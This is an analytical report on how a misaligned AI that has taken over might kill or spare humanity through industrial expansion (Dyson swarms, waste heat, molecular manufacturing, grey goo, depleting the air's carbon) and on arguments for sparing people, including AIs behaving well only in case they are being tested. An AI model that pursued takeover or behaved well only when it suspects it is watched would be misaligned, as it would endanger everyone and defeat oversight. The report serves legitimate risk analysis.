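The Earth would freeze if the AI sent the energy elsewhere, for example by beaming it out of the solar system. If a third of the Sun's output left this way and the rest reached us as heat, the balance equation used for waste heat gives an average surface temperature of about −13 °C. This figure is rough because the atmosphere absorbs infrared differently from sunlight.

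If no energy reached Earth, most land would fall below freezing within weeks. The sea holds far more heat, so its surface would take months or years to freeze. Ice insulates well, so after a century it would be only about 100 metres thick. Liquid water would remain underneath for many thousands of years, long after humans had died out.

An AI that used solar cells might prefer a larger swarm, since the cells work badly when hot. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) found that only a sphere extending beyond the Earth's orbit could keep the cells cool enough and still let life continue here. Such a sphere would not block our sunlight, but it would radiate heat back at the Earth. A complete sphere would warm the Earth by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

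Peters's compromise is a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would capture 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C, but it would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. A sphere at that distance has thirty times the area of one at Mercury's distance, so an AI that wanted to save material would have a reason to build inside our orbit and take our sunlight.

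### A hole or a ring

A collector near Mercury's orbit shades the Earth only while it is between us and the Sun, so the swarm could leave a hole for our sunlight. Because the Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, letting through light from its whole disc would take a hole about 860,000 kilometres across, compared with about 4,900 kilometres if the Sun were a point. The larger hole would still be only about one part in 70,000 of the swarm.

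The hole would have to follow the Earth around the Sun once a year. Collectors at Mercury's distance complete an orbit in 88 days, so they would keep flying into it. Each would have to steer around the hole or turn edge-on for the few hours it took to cross.

A permanently open ring along the Earth's whole path would take up about 0.7 percent of the sphere and wouldn't have to move, but orbiting collectors couldn't keep it clear. Every orbit around the Sun either lies in the plane of the Earth's orbit or crosses it twice, so any orbiting collector would pass through the ring.

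Only collectors that do not orbit could keep the ring clear. Wikipedia's *Dyson sphere* describes *statites*, collectors that hover because the pressure of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity. Even a perfect mirror can hover only if it weighs less than about 1.5 grams per square metre. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, which is too heavy to hover, so the AI would have to keep moving or turning them out of our light for as long as the swarm existed.

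## Could the Earth's matter, living things included, be turned into something else?

Yudkowsky's line about atoms combines three claims. An AI might use human bodies as material, living things as fuel, or the planet's rock as material. The amounts differ so much that each claim needs a separate calculation.

### Bodies as raw material

The world's eight billion people weigh about 400 million tonnes. The Earth's crust weighs about 75 billion times as much, or 3 × 10¹⁹ tonnes, judging by figures in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000).

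A human body is 23 percent carbon by weight, while rock is 0.03 percent carbon. For an AI that built its machines mainly from carbon, bodies would be a concentrated but very small source of it.

| Where the carbon is | Billions of tonnes | Compared with all human bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 0.09 | 1 |
| All living things | 550 to 1,100 | 6,000 to 12,000 times |
| Air | 900 | 10,000 times |
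| Coal | 10,000 to 20,000 | 100,000 to 200,000 times |
| Dissolved in the sea | 38,000 | 400,000 times |
| Rock | 10 million | 100 million times |

Most of these estimates are Freitas's. The figure for air is based on today's carbon dioxide level, and the lower figure for living things comes from a 2018 census by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo.

Human bodies would also be a poor source of energy. Burning all of them would release about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in half a minute. An AI might use the atoms of people it had killed for some other reason, but it would be unlikely to seek people out for their atoms.

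### Living things as fuel

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day. He gives the figure from memory, but it is roughly right for land. Freitas estimates that the average square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter containing 100 million joules, while a day's sunshine delivers around 10 million.

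Based on the 2018 census, all living things contain about 2 × 10²² joules of chemical energy, as much as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in two days. Freitas's older estimate is equivalent to about nine days of sunlight. The total is low because the sea covers 70 percent of the planet and holds very little living matter.

The biosphere stores about as much energy as two days of sunlight, enough to run present-day civilisation for about 30 years. It could therefore be a valuable fuel for an AI with a small industry, but an industry using 10,000 terawatts (TW) would exhaust it in less than four weeks. The remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium contain about 30 times as much energy as the biosphere, and they lie in concentrated deposits.

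An AI would have a better reason to burn plants if it was clearing the land anyway. Binder's solar film, with its share of the cables and batteries, takes about 36 million joules per square metre to build. A power station could get about 40 million joules of electricity from the plants on an average square metre. Burning the plants could therefore supply the energy to build the panels that replaced them. This would give the AI a one-time saving of about ten days, the time the panels would need to generate that energy themselves.

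A commenter named Paul, replying to Soares, called the gain from burning the biosphere "a rounding error". He thought climate damage from rapid industrialisation was a much more plausible danger.

### The crust and the planet

Rock would be far more useful to an AI than living things because there is so much more of it. The Earth contains about half of the matter in the four rocky planets, including most of the metals and silicon within easy reach of existing factories.

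Rock contains very little usable energy. Freitas calculates that a cubic metre of it gives off less than a millionth of a watt through natural radioactivity, while proposed microscopic machines would need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. An AI would have to bring in power from elsewhere, so heat and sunlight would limit how fast it could use the crust.

Freitas uses an estimate of 100 million joules per kilogram for making microscopic machines. Making steel takes about a fifth as much energy per kilogram, and making aluminium about twice as much. If turning rock into machinery took 100 million joules per kilogram, an industry using 10,000 TW could process about 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms a year, equivalent to a layer of rock 8 millimetres deep over all the land. At that rate, processing the whole crust would take nearly ten million years.

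Taking the Earth apart and moving the pieces into space requires much more energy. For a uniform sphere, the minimum is

*E* = 3*GM*²/5*R*,

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the planet's mass and *R* is its radius. For the Earth this comes to 2.2 × 10³² joules, and the true figure is slightly higher because the core is dense. The Sun gives off that much in about a week.

A week is too short an estimate, as 31 years was for Mercury, because the planet would have to shed the waste heat. If the machines lost as much energy in heat as they spent on lifting, and kept the surface at 2,000 K, dismantling the Earth would take about 17,000 years. Lifting a kilogram off the Earth also takes about seven times as much energy as lifting one off Mercury. An AI that wanted material in space would do better to start with Mercury or the asteroids.

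The Earth's rock is the only one of the three resources that could matter much to an AI with planet-scale goals, but people would die long before it ran out. An industry large enough to use a noticeable part of the crust would already have taken their farmland or overheated them. The AI would also need something like a Dyson swarm before it could dismantle the planet, and the swarm could starve people first.

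### The case for molecular manufacturing

An AI could dig up and process the Earth's surface with ordinary mines and smelters, but *molecular manufacturing*, the proposed building of objects atom by atom with tiny machines, might be much faster. In the Sable story, the AI uses it to expand from a laboratory to construction across the planet.

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed *mechanosynthesis*, in which a machine holds reactive molecules and pushes them together at a chosen spot. This would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the molecules would meet only where the machine put them.

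Drexler argues that tiny machines could work fast because their parts have less far to travel. A part a millionth of the size can repeat its motion a million times as often, so a kilogram of tiny machines could in principle handle a million times as much material per second as a kilogram of full-sized ones. He calculated that a factory of such machines could produce its own mass in about 1,000 seconds.

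The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a family of carbon molecules, thought such machines were impossible. In 2001 he argued that a machine placing atoms one by one would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms nearby. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit, because they would be made of atoms themselves, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

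*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters in which the two men argued about whether such machines could be built. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that would grip individual atoms. He argued that the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to each other, so a machine only has to position the molecule, as enzymes do in living cells.

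Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning arms instead of enzymes, and would work without a solvent. In his last letter, Smalley compared chemistry to love, where pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall for each other. He expected the reactions that work reliably when molecules are pushed together to make up "a very, very short list".

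The objection about fingers was poor because it attacked a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. The objection about the short list was much better. Drexler had calculations, but nobody had built anything close to his factory. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that no one had managed to sustain a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology. That was a fair comment on the critics, but it was little evidence of whether the machines would work.

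### Ten months on diamond, eighteen atoms on silicon

The computational physicist and blogger titotal (2023) wrote in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* that Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a collaboration in the early 2000s to build a molecular factory out of very stiff, diamond-like materials. They hoped to have working factories on sale by 2030. Nearly everyone involved worked on theory.

One simulation tested a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The main difficulty was releasing the atoms, which tended to come away again with the tool. The better of two versions failed four times out of five, but in a later simulation it succeeded every time.

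The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond, got a few blurry images of the surface, and switched to silicon. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had used this kind of equipment to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. titotal considered the research "fairly dead" and guessed that such factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate, if they were possible at all.

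The research has since revived. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, placed carbon atoms on silicon one pair at a time. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors.

Their tools are cage-shaped molecules that stand on a surface, each holding up a reactive pair of carbon atoms. The researchers lower a silicon chip onto a tool until the carbon bonds to a prepared spot, then pull the chip away. If the right bond breaks, the carbon stays on the chip. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. They also added a second pair on top of the first to make a chain of four atoms. Their largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms.

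*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion experiment that used a similar tool on bare silicon. The tool left its carbon behind only about 54 percent of the time, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The calculated strengths of the two bonds that could break were within 1 percent of each other, so theory couldn't reliably predict the result. The researchers then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon to strengthen one of the bonds. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

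These results answer part of Smalley's objection. The tools make and break chosen bonds in a vacuum, without fingers, enzymes or water. But his list is still short, and the experiments are far from a factory. Most took place at 4 K, just above absolute zero. Freitas estimates that the simplest machine that could copy itself would contain about 70 million atoms. At a success rate of 93 percent per step, fewer than one in a thousand attempts would get through 100 steps without a mistake. Blue and colleagues could remove some stray atoms afterwards, which they describe as a preliminary form of error correction.

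A superintelligence might get much further. titotal's estimate of 60 years assumes the current rate of research, and his discussion of AI deliberately leaves out an intelligence explosion. He expects slow simulations, sample preparation and equipment to delay even a very capable AI. The germanium result partly supports him, since the researchers needed an experiment to find out which bond would break, but it also shows how much one well-chosen change can achieve. Sable's single week still looks very short, because the AI would have to start with equipment people had built for their own use.

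### Machines that eat the biosphere

Drexler warned in 1986 that tiny machines able to feed on living things might copy themselves until nothing was left, a scenario known as "grey goo". Freitas asked how fast this could happen and what would limit it.

Freitas thinks the shortest plausible time for one of these machines to copy itself is about 100 seconds. At that rate, they could convert the biosphere in a few hours. Spreading on the wind from a single place would take about a month, but machines released in many places at once would have much shorter distances to cover. A shortage of sulphur, which several designs need, might slow copying by a factor of up to 41.

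Heat is a stricter limit. Building machines from living matter releases energy, and if the machines double in number too quickly, the heat cooks the matter they are consuming. Once they reach the highest temperature they can tolerate, they have to multiply more slowly. Half of the heat is released during the last doubling, because half of all the machines are built then.

Freitas concludes that consuming the biosphere with only 4 °C of warming would take about 20 months. By his own definitions, this looks too long. He assumes 100 million joules of heat for each kilogram of finished machine, but multiplies that figure by the mass of the whole biosphere, even though he says that less than a quarter of that mass can become machines, and only half of those are built in the last doubling. The third column of the table corrects for this.

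| Average surface temperature allowed | Last doubling, according to Freitas | Last doubling, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 19 months | 2 months |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 13 days |
| 47 °C | 46 days | 6 days |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 2 days |

Freitas leaves out the greenhouse effect, so his calculation starts with the Earth at about 8 °C. Even with the effect included, machines that consumed the biosphere in hours would give off far too much heat to go unnoticed, as he argues. But people would have weeks or months to respond to a slower attack, rather than nearly two years.

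Freitas's paper supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that heat would limit the machines, but even his uncorrected energy total is about 1/8,000 of what it would take to boil the oceans away. The energy in all living things, spread evenly through the sea, would warm it by about a hundredth of a degree.

Machines floating in the air would leave much less time. Freitas considers a version that runs on sunlight and takes its material from the air, so it would add little heat. In his example, a single machine's descendants could block most of the Sun's light in two days, going from 1 percent of that coverage to all of it in the last three and a half hours. He thinks dust monitors could detect the machines earlier, and that people could clear the air with machines built in advance.

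Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, likewise concluded that defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop. They assumed that human authorities would have technology as good as the attacker's. If a superintelligence already controlled the best factories, people who detected an attack early would still have little ability to stop it.

### Factories that stay put

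Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that fear of runaway machines had distracted people from more serious questions. He and Chris Phoenix had just argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that copy themselves in the wild. Such a machine must find and digest food, power itself and carry all the equipment for making a copy. A factory supplied with purified materials and electricity can leave out most of that, which makes it simpler and more efficient.

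This is a good reason not to expect grey goo by accident, but it is much less reassuring about a superintelligence, because a fixed factory can still make more factories. In his letters to Smalley, Drexler described desktop factories that could build more of themselves. An AI that built billions of them would still need land, power and a way to get rid of the heat.

Fixed factories also avoid some of the objections in bhauth (2023), *grey goo is unlikely*, a blog post on the chemistry of tiny replicators. Placing carbon atoms on diamond requires very reactive ingredients and a high vacuum, but bhauth argues that a machine the size of a cell couldn't hold a vacuum. Gas would leak in whenever material passed through the wall, and pumping it out would take too much energy. A machine filled with water instead would need soft, flexible molecules to control its reactions, which would make it more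 or less a living cell, with the mechanical arms as "a redundant side system to enzymatic life".

A building can hold a vacuum, as the laboratory in Ottawa does. bhauth's argument therefore makes a factory full of tiny machines look more plausible than a cloud of them in the open air. One reader of the post suggested using something like biology for rapid growth and dry machinery for valuable products such as computers.

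### What bacteria prove

Some bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, so physics clearly allows small, fast replicators. Drexler's 1,000 seconds is in the same range.

A short doubling time in ideal conditions is a poor guide to how far a replicator could spread. If a bacterium and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Bacteria have existed for more than three billion years without doing so, because they run out of food. A shortage of iron likewise limits the growth of algae in much of the open ocean.

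Bacteria also don't build power plants, and Forethought doubts that anything so simple could produce a whole economy. The diamond-like machines would have to do much more than a bacterium while reproducing just as fast, and no existing organism does both.

Evolution has not necessarily found the best way to do everything. Plants and other photosynthesisers store energy at a rate of about 140 TW, roughly 0.1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Commercial solar panels convert more than 20 percent of the light that hits them into electricity. An AI could therefore capture far more energy than living things do, even if its machines never copied themselves as fast as bacteria.

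### Changing the air

An AI could also kill crops by taking the carbon dioxide they need. The air contains about 430 parts per million, and wheat, rice and most other plants can barely grow at 100. To reach that level, the AI would have to remove about 700 billion tonnes of carbon. If turning the carbon into machines took 100 million joules per kilogram, an industry using 1,000 TW could do it in a little over two years. It would take somewhat longer if we count the carbon dioxide that the sea would release to replace some of what was removed. Solar panels producing that much power would fit on the world's deserts and other barren land.

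Taking carbon from the air is one of the few ways an industry could cause a famine without touching farmland or overheating the planet. But an AI that wanted carbon would probably start with coal, which holds more than ten times as much carbon as the air, in a far more concentrated form. Taking it from the air makes more sense for small machines scattered over the planet, like Sable's.

Burning all the coal would have the opposite effect, raising carbon dioxide to at least 5,000 parts per million before the sea absorbed any. At the usual estimate of 3 °C for each doubling, this would warm the Earth by more than 10 °C.

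Removing the oxygen is much harder. Oxygen corrodes metal, so a machine civilisation might prefer to do without it, though painting the machines would be a far easier way to protect them. Burning every living thing on Earth would use up only about 0.5 percent of the oxygen, and binding all of it in rust would take more iron than the world's steelworks could make in a million years at their present rate.

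Mining on a planetary scale might even add oxygen to the air, because oxygen makes up nearly half the weight of ordinary rock. If an AI extracted all the metal and silicon from the top six metres of the land and let the oxygen escape, the amount in the air would roughly double, and plants would catch fire far more easily. The extraction would take more than a century at 10,000 TW.

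## Would it spare people, since sparing them costs so little?

Many people expect a superintelligence to leave us alone even if it cares nothing for us, because it would have so much else to take. An AI that left the Earth its sunlight would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, roughly the same share as one second of an 80-year life. The Earth also makes up less than a quarter of one percent of the combined mass of the planets.

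Yudkowsky replied in September 2024 by comparing the AI to the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion. The Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 of that fortune, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it. Likewise, an AI that leaves a gap in its Dyson swarm to let sunlight reach the Earth loses a little energy, and it gets nothing in return if it has no interest in anyone on Earth.

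He is right about a completely indifferent AI, which would have no reason to give up even a little energy or matter to spare people. But an AI with even a very weak reason to spare them might do so, because it would have to give up so little. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether an AI would have such a reason, and how weak the reason could be and still be enough.

### What the powerful pay for

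The comparison with Arnault is less convincing as a guide to how an AI would behave. He has to refuse most strangers because there are so many of them. Giving everyone in the world $77 would cost about $620 billion, more than three times his fortune, whereas an AI in our solar system would have to spare only one inhabited planet.

Yudkowsky answers that a fortune could be spent on endlessly many things. Someone who spent it at random, $77 at a time, would run out of money after fewer than three billion purchases, very likely without giving you $77. But an AI wouldn't choose at random, and humanity is a conspicuous candidate because people built the AI and wrote most of what it learned from. Arnault has also given something like $100 million to charity, which is about 0.06 percent of his fortune and more than a million times $77.

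In the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, one people has been spared and another was nearly wiped out. The Sentinelese, perhaps a hundred people who drive off visitors with arrows, live on an island of about 60 square kilometres. India could easily take the island but forbids anyone to go near it, and so gives up the use of about one part in 55,000 of its territory. The Great Andamanese lived on larger islands nearby, where the British began building a penal colony in 1858. Disease and fighting reduced the Great Andamanese from several thousand people to 19 by 1961.

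The powerful do sometimes make small sacrifices for people who offer them nothing, as India does for the Sentinelese. But Indian officials are human beings who can imagine being Sentinelese, and it also helped that hardly anyone wanted the island.

### Factories start on Earth

An AI would at first want to build where people live, because that is where the factories, mines and power lines are. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is a tiny share of what a finished Dyson swarm would collect, but until the swarm exists, the Earth is the AI's entire economy, and the machines it builds first will build all the others. Going to space wouldn't require it to stop building on Earth.

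An AI without rivals would lose only time by sparing people. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that keeping people alive, in shelters if necessary, would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month. He guesses that preserving the Earth itself would delay it longer, but probably by less than a year. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also guessed in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* that keeping the planet livable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year.

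An AI that wants as many galaxies as possible would lose some by waiting, because the universe is expanding and the most distant galaxies it could reach keep moving out of range. The table gives this report's own calculations for several things an AI might give up.

| What the AI gives up | Share it loses |
|---|---|
| Sunlight for the whole Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| A year's delay in leaving for other galaxies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the universe it could reach |
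| A month's delay | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the universe it could reach |
| A kilowatt each for eight billion people in shelters | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output |

The AI could also avoid much of the delay by choosing where to build. Deserts and other barren land could hold 1,100 TW of Binder's solar film, which would be plenty to begin dismantling Mercury. Covering all the farmland as well would add fewer than one and a half doublings.

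These losses are tiny only for a patient AI. If it values results 1 percent less for each year it waits, a month's delay loses it about 0.08 percent of everything it could achieve, over 50 million times the figure in the table. Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience would also make an AI less eager to take over and more willing to accept a deal from humans.

Rivalry between AIs is a bigger obstacle to sparing people. If two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month, and one stops for a month to build shelters for people, its share of the total falls from a half to a third. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily.

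### A little concern for people

Christiano thinks an AI might well care slightly about people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on things they barely value, such as showing respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be similarly messy, and thinks training could easily leave it with some small concern for the civilisation that made it. He knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that rules this out.

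Soares replied that making a very capable AI care even slightly is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, he and Yudkowsky argue that the AI would have to care in just the right way. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might first edit them to suit its other preferences, much as people who love nature might get rid of parasites that eat animals alive. One that wanted to grant people's wishes might let the first person who wished to destroy everyone do so. An AI that counted all animals equally might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals.

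Christiano found this a strange idea of kindness. He argued that humans who wanted to help a weaker species that could talk would notice that it didn't want to die, and could leave it alive without a complete theory of its deeper values. In response, Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them rather than kill them, though he still considered a good outcome unlikely.

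Christiano's point seems stronger for bare survival than for a good life. "Don't kill them" is a much simpler instruction than "give them what they would want if they were wiser", and an AI could follow the first while getting the second badly wrong.

A slight concern for people may not be enough to save them, depending on how the AI weighs it against everything else. By delaying for a year, an AI would lose somewhat less than one galaxy on average, or roughly 70 billion stars, which is more than 2,000 stars a second. If it valued human survival as highly as owning a thousand stars, it would wait less than half a second to save us. An AI willing to give up a billionth of whatever it has to keep people alive would wait about five years.

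A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* illustrated the same objection with fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of his fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he means the kind of concern that leads someone to set aside a share of the budget, and that people often have it. He thinks even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The reader agreed about people but thought this was a poor model of an AI that developers had trained by rewarding it for results.

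Nobody knows which kind of concern training would produce, and whether people survive depends on whether it is the half-second kind or the five-year kind. Weak preferences can also count against us. Even if sparing people would take almost none of an AI's resources, a slight wish to turn this particular planet into a data centre, or to make it beautiful by some inhuman standard, could be enough for the AI to get rid of them.

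An AI could also care enough about people to spare them, yet never act on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at pursuing very small goals that need few resources and have nothing to do with their main work. He thinks it is plausible but unlikely that an AI would fail in this way.

### Could people earn their keep?

Economists have known for two centuries that a country can gain from trading with another that is worse at producing everything, a principle called *comparative advantage*. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* illustrates it with a master weaver who is better than his apprentice at every task but still has the apprentice wind the bobbins.

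Suppose the master can weave four metres of cloth or wind eight bobbins in an hour, while the apprentice can weave one metre or wind six bobbins. The master gives up half a metre of cloth for each bobbin he winds, while the apprentice gives up only a sixth of a metre. If the master gives the apprentice a third of a metre of cloth per bobbin, both are better off. The apprentice earns two metres an hour, twice what he could weave himself.

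By the same reasoning, an AI that outperformed people at everything could still gain by hiring them for whatever they were least bad at. But the master will never pay more than half a metre per bobbin, which limits the apprentice's wage to three metres an hour. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this wage will cover food and lodging, and if it doesn't, the apprentice starves. The master might also gain more by using the apprentice's space for another loom.

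Horses faced this problem when engines arrived. The number of horses in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, although a horse could still pull a cart just as well. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that people are better placed than horses were because AI would be an imperfect substitute for them, whereas engines replaced horses almost perfectly. It adds that people can use new technology to become more productive, and that they will own the AIs and spend some of the profits on things other people make. A commenter there objected that guaranteed work might not pay enough to live on.

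The ownership argument is probably the best of the three for an economy that people control, but it doesn't help once a misaligned AI has taken over, because people then own only what the AI lets them keep.

To outbid an AI's machines for farmland, a person would have to earn about $88,000 a year for food alone, by this report's own arithmetic. The world uses about 0.6 hectares of farmland per person, most of it pasture. Binder's film would generate 240 kilowatts on that much land in a sunny place, or about 200 allowing for cloudier regions. This is enough to run roughly 200 of today's AI chips with their cooling, or about 400 humanoid robots. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would sell for about $88,000 a year, though the price could change a great deal in an industrial explosion. The person would have to earn that much by doing work that the AI couldn't get more cheaply from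 the 200 chips.

A diet of potatoes and beans would need perhaps a sixth of the land, an area that could generate about 33 kilowatts of solar power. Factories that use electricity to grow edible bacteria might feed someone on about one kilowatt. A worker fed this way would have to compete with only one chip, which would be far easier, though perhaps still too hard if the chip is running a superintelligence. Today's farmland doesn't face this competition because solar panels and the labour to install them cost money. Once robots make both very cheap, good land becomes scarce.

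AIs might also gain more by replacing a trading partner than by trading with one. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart and make something more useful from their atoms. This overstates the importance of the atoms, since people contain very few, but the AI could still put a better worker on their land.

### Law and property

The economist Robin Hanson thinks we should worry more about whether future robots obey laws that protect us than about whether they share our values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares our long-run situation to that of retirees choosing a country to live in. They have few skills to offer, so they mainly need cheap goods and neighbours who respect their property. If robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with us, people could live comfortably on a small share of a very rich economy.

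This avoids the trouble with wages. Someone who owns 0.6 hectares doesn't have to outbid the machines for it, because they would have to pay him for it. Most people own no farmland, but those who own shares in almost anything might do well enough.

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs which depend on the property system would be afraid to undermine it, even if they could take humans' property. An AI that helped to rob humans would have to worry about being robbed next. This fear is easy to understand in an AI that expects newer models to surpass it, because it will someday be in the position humans are in now. Assadi developed the argument in a 2026 interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, which also covered AIs' own retirement.

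In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose, on similar grounds, giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They model today's situation between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. With these rights, the two sides could make many small trades, and each would have something to lose by attacking.

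Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. Nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking his hens' eggs. Two AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds, or build a third AI that both trust, and people couldn't take part in such arrangements. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. We can be fairly sure that the humans there would take over, though we can't say when.

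History supports their view when the line between insiders and outsiders is clear. People have run stable property systems for centuries while taking land from animals and from other peoples. Assadi's argument works better if the line is blurred because AIs differ greatly in ability and perhaps some people have merged with machines. No AI could then be certain of remaining an insider.

Hanson's and Assadi's arguments also depend on there being many AIs, since a single AI in control of everything has no other AIs to reassure. But that is also the world in which an AI that paused to protect people could lose a third or more of its share. And neither property rights nor the voluntary trade in Gans's model would by itself keep the planet cool.

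### Aliens, simulations and tests

An AI might spare people because somebody else would reward it for doing so. It could meet a distant alien civilisation that cared about us and would give it something in return for keeping us alive. Some philosophers also take seriously the idea of *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other would want and act on it. In Christiano's example, a civilisation that kept control of its AI could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and give resources to those that treat their makers kindly. An AI that thought it might be in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind.

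The same reasoning applies to ordinary tests. An AI should leave the Earth its sunlight if it sees more than a 4.5 in ten billion chance that someone is testing whether it spares its makers, and if it would lose everything by failing. It would be hard for any mind to be sure enough that it isn't being tested to put the chance lower than that.

The argument that an AI might spare people in case it is being tested has the same weakness as Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of God's existence makes it wise to believe, and critics answered that a different god might punish belief. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly objected that the AI might equally be in a test that rewards efficiency, or have alien customers who would rather buy a frozen copy of humanity than a living one. The argument's strength depends on how much more likely tests that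 reward mercy are than tests that punish it. I see some reason to think they are more likely, since creatures that build AIs would generally want to survive doing so, but nobody knows by how much.

Greenblatt estimated about a 75 percent chance that trade of some kind would give an AI enough reason to keep people alive, if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. He estimated about a 35 percent chance that the AI would itself care enough about people to keep them alive. Soares finds the decision-theoretic arguments confused, but he thinks it plausible that an AI would store scans of our brains and later sell them to aliens, an outcome most people would not regard as survival.

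### Curiosity

People might be worth studying. Earth has the only known life, and an AI that destroyed it could never repeat the few billion years of evolution that produced it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that a superintelligence could learn about the world without feeling anything like fascination. They add that if it did like interesting minds, it could build more interesting ones than ours, and if it wanted to preserve its own history, it could keep a record of how our atoms were arranged.

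The last reply is the most damaging, because a record takes fewer resources to keep than a living planet, and most scientific questions don't require eight billion subjects. Curiosity is a better reason for an AI to delay killing people than to spare them for good. An AI that didn't yet understand ecosystems or human societies might want to study them while they still functioned, and by the time it finished, it might have moved most of its industry into space.

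### Putting numbers on it

Greenblatt's estimates apply to a future in which misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He puts the chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent, and the chance that a small motive would fail for one of the reasons above at about 20 percent. Together these give about a 70 percent chance that the AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He also sees a 30 percent chance of a larger motive, more than a thousandth of what the AIs care about, which would probably be enough even where a small one failed.

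He concludes that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity in about 25 percent of takeovers and everyone in about 15 percent. When he includes AIs that kill people to win power, or because they actively want people dead or altered, the chance of extinction rises to about 25 percent. He expects about half of humanity to die on average.

In a later comment, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 percent, and put the chance of effective extinction at about 25 percent. He describes the original post as "pretty low-effort notes", so the range of opinion matters more than the exact figures. One reader of Redwood Research's post shared many of his intuitions but put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If that estimate replaced the 85 percent, a small motive would save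 people from industrial expansion only about one time in ten.

Christiano once gave about even odds that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. In *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*, he attributes less than half of that risk to an AI that doesn't care about people at all and kills them as a side effect. He also counts wars during the takeover, AIs that care a little but fail to coordinate, AIs that would have to give up too much to spare us, and AIs with something like spite.

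### Alive, but not in charge

An AI might spare people without preserving the world they live in. The options Greenblatt describes that would take the fewest resources are shelters on a ruined planet and *uploads*, digital copies of people's brains that run on computers. He thinks uploads might take about a trillionth of an AI's resources, and preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth. He counts uploading as death only if the person would object to it after thinking it over. Many people would call it death regardless, and by their definition his estimates are too low.

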